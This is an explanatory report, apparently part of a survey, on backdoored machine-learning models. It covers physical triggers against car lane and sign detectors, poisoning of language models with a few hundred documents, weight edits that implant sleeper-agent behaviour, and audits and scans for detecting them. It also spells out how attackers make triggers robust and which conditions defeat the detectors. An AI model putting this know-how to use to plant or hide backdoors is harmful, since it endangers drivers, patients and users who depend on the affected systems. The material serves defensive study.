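### What the street does to a trigger

Abbasi and colleagues note that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Zhang and colleagues measured this sensitivity for the two-cone trigger by changing one condition at a time in edited images. Their score is the share of lane points the detector places within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them.

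A white patch that had no visible effect on one detector scored 52.6% to 52.9% in every condition, so a failed attack appears to score about 53% on this measure. On LaneATT, the cones scored 94% in their original position. The score fell to 55% when the cones were somewhere else, 52% in shadow and 51% in bright sunlight, so the trigger had almost stopped working. It fell only to 79% in rain. The mud trigger scored at least 87% in all of these conditions.

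How well a trigger works also depends on its distance and angle from the camera. *Detector Collapse* (2024) describes physical tests of several triggers at five angles and five distances. A printed chessboard activated the backdoor in 93% of frames when the camera faced it directly but only 15% to 17% from the sides. At the greatest distance, the chessboard never worked, but a real basketball worked in 41% of frames. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so a trigger that works only at close range has little time to affect the car's path. A larger object might work from farther away.

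In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that a trigger's position in the image can matter just as much. They trained a detector with the trigger always in the top-left corner, then tried 144 positions across the image, where the backdoor's success rate averaged only about 4%. They made the backdoor more reliable by training the detector on pictures of a mug in different places, at different sizes and from several angles.

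Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, used an ordinary T-shirt as a trigger that made detectors miss the person wearing it. They filmed 19 videos and found that the effect was robust to changes in distance, angle, movement and light. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), earlier attacks generally sought such robustness by simulating as many real-world variations of the trigger as possible.

Attackers can therefore recover much of the reliability a trigger loses on real streets by training the backdoor for those conditions. But a trigger that works in many forms is more likely to appear by chance. If ordinary mud activates the backdoor, for example, the developer may discover the problem during test drives.

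### How many chances a trigger gets

A car's camera records many frames per second, so even a weak trigger has repeated chances to work. Suppose it succeeds on 20% of frames and the frames are independent. The chance of at least one activation in 10 frames is then:

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{10} = 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

At 10 frames per second, this means an 89% chance in one second of driving.

Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring frames show the same object in nearly the same light and from nearly the same position. Whatever made the trigger fail in one frame will probably make it fail in the next. In the extreme case, the trigger works on every frame in one approach out of five and on none in the rest. It still succeeds on 20% of frames overall, but the chance that it activates at least once in 10 frames from the same approach is only 20%.

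The average of the chessboard results is misleading. The trigger never worked at the greatest distance, so extra frames wouldn't have helped there. Across all five distances, it worked in about 35% of frames, which would give it a 99% chance of working at least once in 10 independent frames.

A single wrong frame may also have no effect on the car. Tracking software can keep an object in memory for a few frames after the detector loses it, and a car can't change direction much in a tenth of a second. If the car responds only to errors that last three frames in a row, and frames are independent, the chance of a response in 10 frames is about 5%. In the all-or-nothing case, it is still 20%. Similarity between frames therefore makes brief errors less likely but makes sustained errors, which are more dangerous, more likely.

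### How exposed a car is

Driving developers often pay outside companies to label their images. In the cone experiment, 20 mislabelled images were enough, so a single dishonest supplier could seriously damage a lane detector. Parsons and Li describe an attack in which an outsider with no access to the dataset places an object where data-collection vehicles will scan it, but they haven't tried this on a real road. Sign detectors may be harder to attack through data alone, and Dunnett and colleagues' results suggest that the greater risk comes from whoever trains the model or supplies its pre-trained weights.

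Delivering the trigger can be as easy as setting out two cones or putting a sticker on a sign. The attacker needs no access to the car, but has to position the trigger correctly and can't easily choose a victim, because a fixed trigger affects every passing car that has the backdoored model. *FIGhost* points out that someone also has to return to remove the trigger, which increases the risk of getting caught.

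A brief steering error caused by a backdoor may do no harm on an empty road but could kill someone beside oncoming traffic. A backdoor can also slow a car's reactions. One attack in *Detector Collapse* flooded a detector with false objects, which cut its speed on one graphics card from 159 to 7 frames per second. At the slower rate, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 2 metres between frames.

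An attentive driver may be able to correct a driver-assistance system's mistake, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so it depends more on its other sensors and software.

### What sensor fusion, maps and tracking may catch

Combining camera and lidar data, known as sensor fusion, can make a camera trigger less effective, but an attacker can design a trigger with fusion in mind. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied systems that keep only the parts of the camera data that line up with lidar points. These points are sparse and fall in different places from scene to scene, so most of a trigger sticker never reaches the final detector. They found that this weakened existing camera attacks. They then designed a trigger for fused systems that made the detector miss vehicles or underestimate their size.

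A stored map can show a car where to expect a stop sign or where the lanes normally run. It can't show where pedestrians are, and it may be wrong around roadworks, where traffic cones are common. Tracking can correct an error that lasts one or two frames, but a trigger that works throughout the car's approach could defeat it.

The sign and robot-car experiments don't measure how much either safeguard would help. Dunnett and colleagues scored individual images, and Zhang and colleagues tested a robot car that followed a simple program based on the detected lanes.

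UN Regulation No. 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to monitor for attacks, but it doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors in trained models.

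## Auditing where the data and the weights came from

The first check is to find out what went into the model and who handled it, because this determines which later checks are possible. A buyer with the training data can search it for poisoned examples, and a buyer with the original weights can compare them with the delivered ones. A buyer with neither has to scan the finished model without a reference, which is harder.

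### Listing what went into the model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads chest X-rays. The supplier started from a public model, fine-tuned it on scans from three other hospitals and paid a contractor to label them. It also delivered an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a larger model to a particular task. The hospital's list could look like this:

| Component | What to record | How a backdoor could get in |
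|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | Publisher, exact version, download date | The publisher, or an intruder in its storage, alters the weights |
| Fine-tuning data | Source of each batch, who labelled it, later edits | A contributor adds or relabels examples |
| Adapter or learned prompt | Author, and the base model it belongs to | The adapter contains the backdoor while the base model stays clean |
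| Teacher model, if the supplier used one | The same details as for the pre-trained model | The student learns the backdoor from the teacher's outputs |
| Each later update | Who made it and what changed | Poisoned records return when someone retrains the model |

The list will probably have gaps. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and pre-trained models it relies on. They still recommend rigorous data sourcing and checks on a model's provenance (its documented history) as one of several layers of defence. Gaps also show which checks can't be done. If the supplier can't name the base model, nobody can compare the delivered weights with the original.

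### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight in a model file changes its hash, so a buyer can check a downloaded model by comparing its hash with the one the publisher announced. The buyer should get the publisher's hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who replaces the file there can replace the hash as well.

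A digital signature reduces this problem. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this file. The buyer still needs to get the right public key from a trustworthy source.

Neither check can reveal a backdoor that was in the file when the publisher signed it. If the publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the backdoored model will still have a valid signature.

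A company should check a model's file each time it puts the model into service, not only when it downloads it. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Microsoft warns that an attacker could use a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system to alter weights, including those of models the company built itself. A Russian news report, *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), describes Microsoft's work on cryptographic signatures for models, alongside provenance checks and a restriction to trusted publishers on Foundry, its platform for AI models.

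### Comparing the weights with the original

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a method for putting a backdoor into a language model by editing its stored weights without retraining it. They found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits when asked to look for them, but reliable detection required the original weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

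Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, the hashes should match. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, nearly every weight may differ, and the buyer has to look at how the changes are distributed. One simple measure, for each neuron $j$, is:

$$d_j = \frac{\lVert w_j - w_j^{0} \rVert}{\lVert w_j^{0} \rVert}$$

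Here $w_j$ is the list of weights attached to the neuron in the delivered model, $w_j^{0}$ is the same list in the original model, and the double bars give a list's overall size. In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, fine-tuning might change almost all of them by 1% to 3%. If eight have changed by 400%, an analyst should start with those eight. Microsoft's guidance relies on the same contrast between legitimate fine-tuning, which changes weights broadly, and implanted neurons, which involve large changes to a few weights.

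How well this works in practice is unknown. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft recommended using AI agents as auditors without giving operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't mean the agents would catch an attacker who designs around them. Microsoft advises platforms to state clearly that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

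The comparison also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the base model, because an identical copy will pass. A backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data may be hard to see as well, because it changes many weights, just as legitimate fine-tuning does. The attack on medical prompts that Khan and colleagues studied never changed the base model's weights, so a buyer has to check adapters and prompts separately.

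### How few poisoned documents are enough

Buyers who can get the training data should inspect it, but the poisoned part may be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a language model's training text or a fixed number of documents. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model, so the attack seemed less practical as models grew.

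The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and in the main comparison each was trained on an amount of text proportional to its size. The backdoor was meant to make them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

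Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

The same pattern appeared with other target behaviours. In a public model with 6.9 billion weights, the trigger switched the output from English to German. When the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's strength depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

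An auditor therefore can't assume that a large dataset dilutes the poison, or accept a dataset because only a tiny share of it looks suspicious. An attacker with access to popular websites could plant far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model.

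Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text survives the further training that companies use to turn a language model into a helpful and safe assistant. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in one particular situation, may need more poisoned examples. The study also covers only language models, so its results don't show how many poisoned files an attack on a very large malware dataset would need.

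### Why reading a sample is weak

Suppose a dataset has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and an auditor picks 100,000 at random to read. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is:

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{100{,}000{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.25} \approx 0.22$$

So 78% of such samples would contain no poisoned documents. At one minute per document, reading one sample would take almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 weeks for one full-time reader. A sample would need about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document.

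The reader also has to recognise that a document is poisoned. If readers notice half of the poisoned documents they see, the chance of finding any falls from 22% to about 12%. A page that ends in gibberish looks odd, but ordinary web data contains plenty of broken pages, and a reader who sees only one poisoned page can't tell that the same phrase comes before the gibberish in 249 others.

Sampling is more likely to turn up poisoned records in a small dataset. The hypothetical lender in the section on credit models had 500 poisoned records among 100,000, so a sample of 1,000 would contain five on average, and at least one more than 99% of the time. But each would look like an ordinary home-improvement loan marked "repaid", so a reviewer would have no reason to question it unless the lender could check the repayment against its accounts.

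### Spectral Signatures

Automated methods can examine every example instead of a sample. Two of the best-known date from 2018, and researchers still use both as baselines. Both rely on the fact that a network trained on poisoned data learns to detect the trigger. As a result, poisoned examples can produce unusual activations inside the network even when they look ordinary to a person.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

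1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label, and record the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces for each.
3. Calculate the average of these lists and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Measure how far each example lies from the average along that direction, and square the distance to get its score.
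6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, repeat for every label, and train a new network on what remains.

In symbols, the score of example $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the network's list of numbers for the example, $\bar{R}$ is the average list for that label, and $v$ is the direction of greatest variation. In an invented class of 90 ordinary and 10 poisoned images, the ordinary ones might lie around −0.9 along $v$ and the poisoned ones around 8.1. Their scores would be about 0.8 and 66, so the poisoned images would be at the top of the list.

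Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. This guarantee is harder to meet when the poison is rarer, since it requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ for a class with 5% poison and about $35\sigma$ for one with 0.5%. The method may still work at shorter distances.

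The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the 16 tests in the main results, removing the suspicious images and retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the rate in a clean network. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images escaped removal, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The procedure failed when applied directly to the pixels, which confirms that it depends on the network's internal numbers.

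An auditor has to guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned examples in advance, because the method removes one and a half times that many from every class. With a limit of 250, it would remove 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750. At least 3,500 of those would be harmless. Accuracy in the experiments stayed between 92% and 93%, so a developer can probably accept losing them. But the method removes as many images from a clean dataset, so the removals aren't evidence of poisoning.

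*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code, where every attack it tested could reach a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The method can fail badly when the poisoned examples resemble the rest of their class inside the network. In most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), it found none of the poisoned examples.

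### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a similar observation. A backdoored network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. In the second case it has detected the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The procedure is:

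1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activity of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Group the examples by class and condense each record to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters of similar examples.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the clustering program always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging them. The simplest is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the smaller cluster usually held about 15% of it. Clean classes usually split more evenly, though some split 70 to 30. Another way is to measure how distinct the two clusters are. One poisoned class scored 0.09 and some clean ones scored 0.11, so no cut-off perfectly separated poisoned classes from clean ones.

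The most reliable way to check whether a suspicious cluster was poisoned was to leave it out, train a new network on the remaining data and have that network classify the excluded examples. If the cluster is legitimate, the new network should mostly agree with the existing labels. In a clean class of handwritten zeros, it labelled 96% of the excluded images as zeros. In the poisoned version, it labelled only 1% as zeros and assigned 90% to the class they had really come from. This method requires training another network for each suspicious cluster.

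The method detected poisoned handwritten digits with nearly 100% accuracy, and poisoned traffic signs and film reviews with 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw digit images instead was only 58.6% accurate. A person could also inspect the clusters for signs of poisoning. One contained stop signs with Post-it notes, all labelled as speed limits, and another contained positive film reviews labelled as negative.

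The conditions were favourable, because the attacker supplied at least 10% of each poisoned class. The reclassification step also depends on the labels being false. In the clean-label attacks on malware detectors, the altered programs are correctly labelled as harmless, so a new network would probably give them the same labels and the cluster would pass the check.

Subtle triggers are also hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that poisoned images don't separate well from ordinary ones when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the method couldn't distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included triggers for natural trojans, which models acquire without an attacker. Many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than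 the sets with triggers.

### Both methods together on medical images

In a September 2026 preprint, Tamang combined the two methods and tested them on CIFAR-10 and the small chest X-rays described in the section on medical models, with the same white square as the trigger. The experiment had 40 training runs, five for each dataset at each poisoning rate (0%, 1%, 5% and 10%).

Each image gets a spectral rank between 0 and 1 within its class, and a clustering flag of 1 if it falls in a suspiciously small cluster or 0 if it doesn't. The combined score is the average of the two. To avoid flagging half of every clean class, the program flags a cluster only if it holds no more than 35% of its class. The average results were:

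| Dataset and poisoning rate | Spectral method, ROC-AUC | Poisoned images flagged by clustering | Combined score, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.545 | 0.0% | 0.545 |

Clustering flagged no clean X-rays in any of the five runs. It also flagged no clean CIFAR-10 images in three runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, which are false positive rates of about 3.5% and 3%. Tamang doesn't know why identical settings gave such different results.

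The combined score was better than the spectral method alone on the X-rays, but the study doesn't establish that it was better than clustering alone. In the one run that Tamang examined closely, a stricter rule that required both methods to agree caught 145 of 235 poisoned images. Clustering alone caught all 235, and neither approach raised a false alarm.

The bottom row of the table is the most important warning, because the backdoor in those models worked 97.2% of the time. All 5,000 poisoned images had the same false label, so they made up half of their class. Clustering could not flag a group that large under the 35% limit. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method also failed, but its scoring formula may be the reason. When half of a class is poisoned, the average lies midway between the two groups, so ordinary and poisoned images are equally far from it and get similar scores.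 An auditor who knew that the classes should be equal could have spotted the problem much more simply by counting images, since the poisoned class had 10,000 and the other nine had about 4,400 each.

Hospitals should treat the X-ray results as a demonstration because they come from one dataset of very small images with a conspicuous trigger, and Tamang did not test attacks designed to avoid detection. The method also needs the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model usually doesn't get. Partly for that reason, TrojAI left the search for poisoned training data out of its programme.

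### Backdoors found in real use

There is no well-documented public case of an attacker using a trained backdoor with a hidden trigger against a real organisation. Reese and colleagues knew of none outside research in January 2026, and Microsoft had not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack as of November 2026.

Attackers have put malicious model files on public repositories, but these aren't cases of backdoored models, because the malicious part is ordinary code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes such files from poisoned models.

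Research demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it to a victim. Some demonstrations used commercial services. Tajalli and colleagues, for example, trained backdoored models on Google's Vertex AI. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

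The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the victim of a backdoor may see just one strange mistake, and few organisations keep the original weights and training data they would need to investigate it.

### What general standards require

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, includes an item, Measure 2.7, on evaluating and documenting an AI system's security and resilience. Tamang's program reports its findings under Measure 2.7, but the framework doesn't prescribe a backdoor test or a pass mark. NIST's companion profile for generative AI lists "Value Chain and Component Integration" as a separate risk, according to *tech extra the model you downloaded*, from the newsletter siliconsandstudio. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and Tamang points out that following it doesn't produce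 technical evidence about a particular model.

The EU's AI Act is binding and more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The Act classes scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, for example, but exempts fraud detection.

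These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 15 doesn't specify which detection method to use or how low its error rates must be, so a provider will still have to justify its choice of checks.

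## Scanning classifiers for a backdoor

A buyer who can't get the training data or the original weights can still examine the finished model. There are two main kinds of scan for a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that consistently makes the model misbehave. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical signs of a backdoor, without running the model. Both normally require the model file, so they are of little use to a buyer who can only send inputs to the supplier's server.

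### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known form of trigger inversion. Making a clean model read every road sign as a speed limit would normally require repainting much of each picture, but in a backdoored model one small sticker is enough on any picture. The attacker's target class is therefore unusually easy to reach, and a buyer can measure this without knowing the trigger.

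The scan takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest change that sends all inputs to it. A change has two parts. The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it completely), and the pattern $\Delta$ gives the replacement colours. The altered version of an image $x$ is:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For a class $y_t$, the scan then solves:

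$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} L\big(f_\theta(A(x, m, \Delta)),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

$X$ is a set of clean images. The sum is small when the model puts the altered images in class $y_t$. $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the total of the numbers in the mask, so a sticker that fully covers a 4 × 4 block of pixels has size 16. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the scan penalises large masks, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the model still put more than 99% of the altered images in $y_t$. The search works much like training, but it adjusts the mask and pattern instead of the weights.

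### Finding the odd class out

The scan now has one mask size per class and has to decide whether any is abnormally small. Suppose a model with ten classes gives 98, 102, 105, 95, 100, 110, 97, 103, 99 and 18. The median is 99.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 5.5, 4.5, 0.5, 10.5, 2.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 81.5, and the median of those distances is 3. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, gives about 4.4. The last class scores:

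$$\frac{|18 - 99.5|}{1.4826 \times 3} \approx 18$$

The threshold is 2, so the scan flags this class. The class with a mask of 110 also scores above 2 (about 2.4), but the scan doesn't flag it because a backdoor makes the mask smaller.

Medians work better here because one extreme value barely moves them. If the score used the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, the mask of 18 would inflate the standard deviation so much that its own score would be only about 3.

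The test can't flag anything in a model with two classes, such as "approve" and "decline". The median then lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both classes score 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one mask is. This may partly explain why Neural Cleanse missed the backdoors in the card-fraud models that Tajalli and colleagues built. For such a model, a buyer would have to compare the mask sizes with those from clean two-class models for the same task.

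### What Neural Cleanse caught and missed

Wang and colleagues tested the scan on six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, and on clean versions of the same models. The class with the smallest mask scored above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. The scan also identified the attacker's class each time, but it wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face model covering 1,283 people, and one in another face model.

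The triggers it recovered did not always match the attacker's. In four of the models, the recovered pattern was in the right place but often smaller than the original. In the other two, it was elsewhere in the image and looked quite different, but it still activated the backdoor. A recovered pattern is therefore good evidence that the model has a shortcut, but it may not show a security team what sticker to look for.

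These were fairly easy cases, because each model had one trigger that worked on all inputs and covered at most 7% of the image. Wang and colleagues also tried harder ones:

- Large triggers don't stand out. On traffic signs, the scan failed when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, or about 19% of the picture. In the model with 1,283 faces, it still found triggers that covered up to 39%.
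- Several backdoors in one model hide each other. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger, small masks were no longer unusual enough to flag reliably. A backdoor that reaches every class, like the one Schneider and colleagues built, should be even harder to catch this way.
- Some triggers work only on certain classes, for example by turning stop signs into speed limits but leaving other signs alone. To find these, the scan has to search every pair of classes separately. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully, but only on one digit model.

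The last case can be slow. Scanning the model with 1,283 faces took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. At that speed, scanning each class of a 43-class model would take about 10 minutes, but searching all 1,806 ordered pairs of classes would take over 7 hours. For the largest face models, Wang and colleagues estimate that scanning just the single classes would take up to 17 days.

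They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early, ranking the classes, and finishing the search only for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones. A later method, K-Arm, devotes most of its computation to whichever class looks most promising at the time. Reese and colleagues report that it reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier scanners, including Neural Cleanse.

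*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) avoids a separate search for each class by feeding an image network a set of universal test patterns that reveal whether it has a backdoor.

#### False alarms from ordinary features

Two classes may be so similar that a small change turns one into the other even in a clean model. Ex-Ray, a method from the TrojAI programme, tries to filter out these cases. Suppose two people in a face-recognition model differ mainly in the nose, and a scan finds a small pattern that makes the model mistake one for the other. Ex-Ray identifies which neurons separate the two faces in clean photographs, then checks which neurons the pattern affects. If the two sets of neurons are largely the same, the pattern probably imitates the other person's nose, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. If the pattern works through different neurons, it remains suspicious.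 According to Reese and colleagues, adding this step improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis begins by reducing millions of weights to a shorter list of statistics. For each layer, an analyst might record the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread and how lopsided the distribution is. The analyst might also compute the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A backdoor can change any of these statistics, because training the model to respond to the trigger changes some of its weights.

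These statistics have no single normal value across models, because the spread of the weights depends on the network's design, task and training time. Analysts therefore collect reference models of the same kind, some clean and some with backdoors they planted, and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. That classifier then scores the suspect model. Some detectors first subtract the weights of a clean reference model, leaving only the differences.

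The number of reference models may matter a lot. The weight-statistics detector scored 0.99 in two TrojAI malware rounds, where it had 120 labelled models to learn from, and 0.72 in the network-traffic round, where it had 48. The tasks also differed, so the number of models may not explain the gap in scores.

#### The order of the neurons

Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with all their connections, without changing what the network does. The mean or maximum of the layer's weights stays the same after such a swap, but a detector that compares models weight by weight may measure a large difference. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them.

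Reese and colleagues report that sorting helped a lot when the models had started training from different random weights. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit-recognition networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of traffic-sign network. For models fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained model, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80. Fine-tuning leaves most neurons where they were, so a weight's position carries useful information that sorting removes.

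#### A check on the last layer

One type of weight analysis does not need reference models. In many networks, the last layer receives only zeros and positive numbers and uses them to score each class. If a backdoor sends every input with the trigger to the attacker's class, the weights leading to that class tend to become unusually large. An analyst can add up the weights for each class and test whether one total stands out. But normal variation differs between designs, so setting a good threshold still takes example models. The method is also meant for triggers that work on inputs from every class.

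#### Why larger models are harder

A small network has little spare capacity, so a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably, whereas in a large network it can be spread over many tiny changes, each well within the normal range. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as the network grew, even with the dataset and type of trigger fixed. They are cautious about the cause because networks of different sizes often differ in design too.

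Larger models also produce more statistics. A detector trained on thousands of statistics from only a hundred reference models can easily find patterns that separate those models by chance and don't hold for other models. Adding reference models would help, but training each one takes more compute as the models grow.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

The broadest comparison of the two methods comes from TrojAI, a program that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Its detectors had to check trained models for backdoors without access to the training data.

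Each round covered one kind of task. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models and divided them into three sets. They released the training set for teams to develop detectors and kept the test set secret. They also held back a third set to check whether detectors were fitted too closely to the test set. Across all rounds, they built 19,264 models, about 71% of which classified images or worked on text.

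The teams never saw the test models. They packaged each detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on machines with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. This prevented anyone from inspecting the models by hand, which mattered because the programme wanted automatic tools. The detectors also had to be fast, with a limit of 10 minutes per model in one object-detection round. Groups outside the programme could also enter.

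### Detection scores by domain

The highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method was:

| Task and year of the round | Trigger inversion and related methods | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 (four rounds) | 0.91 to 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment of a text, 2021 (two rounds) | 0.94 and 0.95 | – |
| Names in a text, 2021 | 0.92 | – |
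| Question answering, 2021 | 0.92 | – |
| Mixed text tasks, 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Question answering, 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 (two rounds) | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.95 |
| Malicious PDFs, 2022 | – | 0.99 |
| Malicious Android apps, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hostile network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

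A dash means the report's results for that method don't include the round. The scores for agents in the middle column come from a method that measured how an agent's decisions responded to small changes in what it saw, without searching for a trigger. A clean agent showed a strong aversion to nearby lava, and a backdoored one didn't.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. The table supports this for object detection in 2023 and for the mixed text tasks, but trigger inversion and weight analysis performed equally well in several rounds, and weight analysis did much better on images in 2022.

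The origin of the models explains some of this. The 2022 image classifiers started from public pre-trained models. Fine-tuned copies of one model have similar weights, so a backdoor is easier to see when comparing them. The early image rounds used models trained from scratch, which start from different random weights and are harder to compare. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion worked better on those. But the 2023 object detectors also started from pre-trained models, and weight analysis did badly on them. That round included several datasets and designs, so each reference model resembled fewer of the test models.

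#### Why the best scores are flattering

Teams could submit a new version of their detector roughly every 12 hours and see how it scored. They could fit the detector to a test set they had never seen by keeping the changes that raised its score. The organisers kept the third set of models to measure this overfitting. In later rounds they released fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

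A method can score well in one round and poorly in the next, even on the same task. One method that compared weights directly scored 0.96 on object detection in 2022 but 0.52 in 2023, hardly better than guessing, and none of its variants exceeded 0.56. The 2022 round was easier for a detector that learns from examples because it had two designs and a single dataset.

The detector for agents did much better. Its developers built it for one simulated game, then used it without adjustment in a version with randomised surroundings, where it still scored 0.98. It relied on how an agent responds to danger, which varied less between the two rounds than the details of the weights did.

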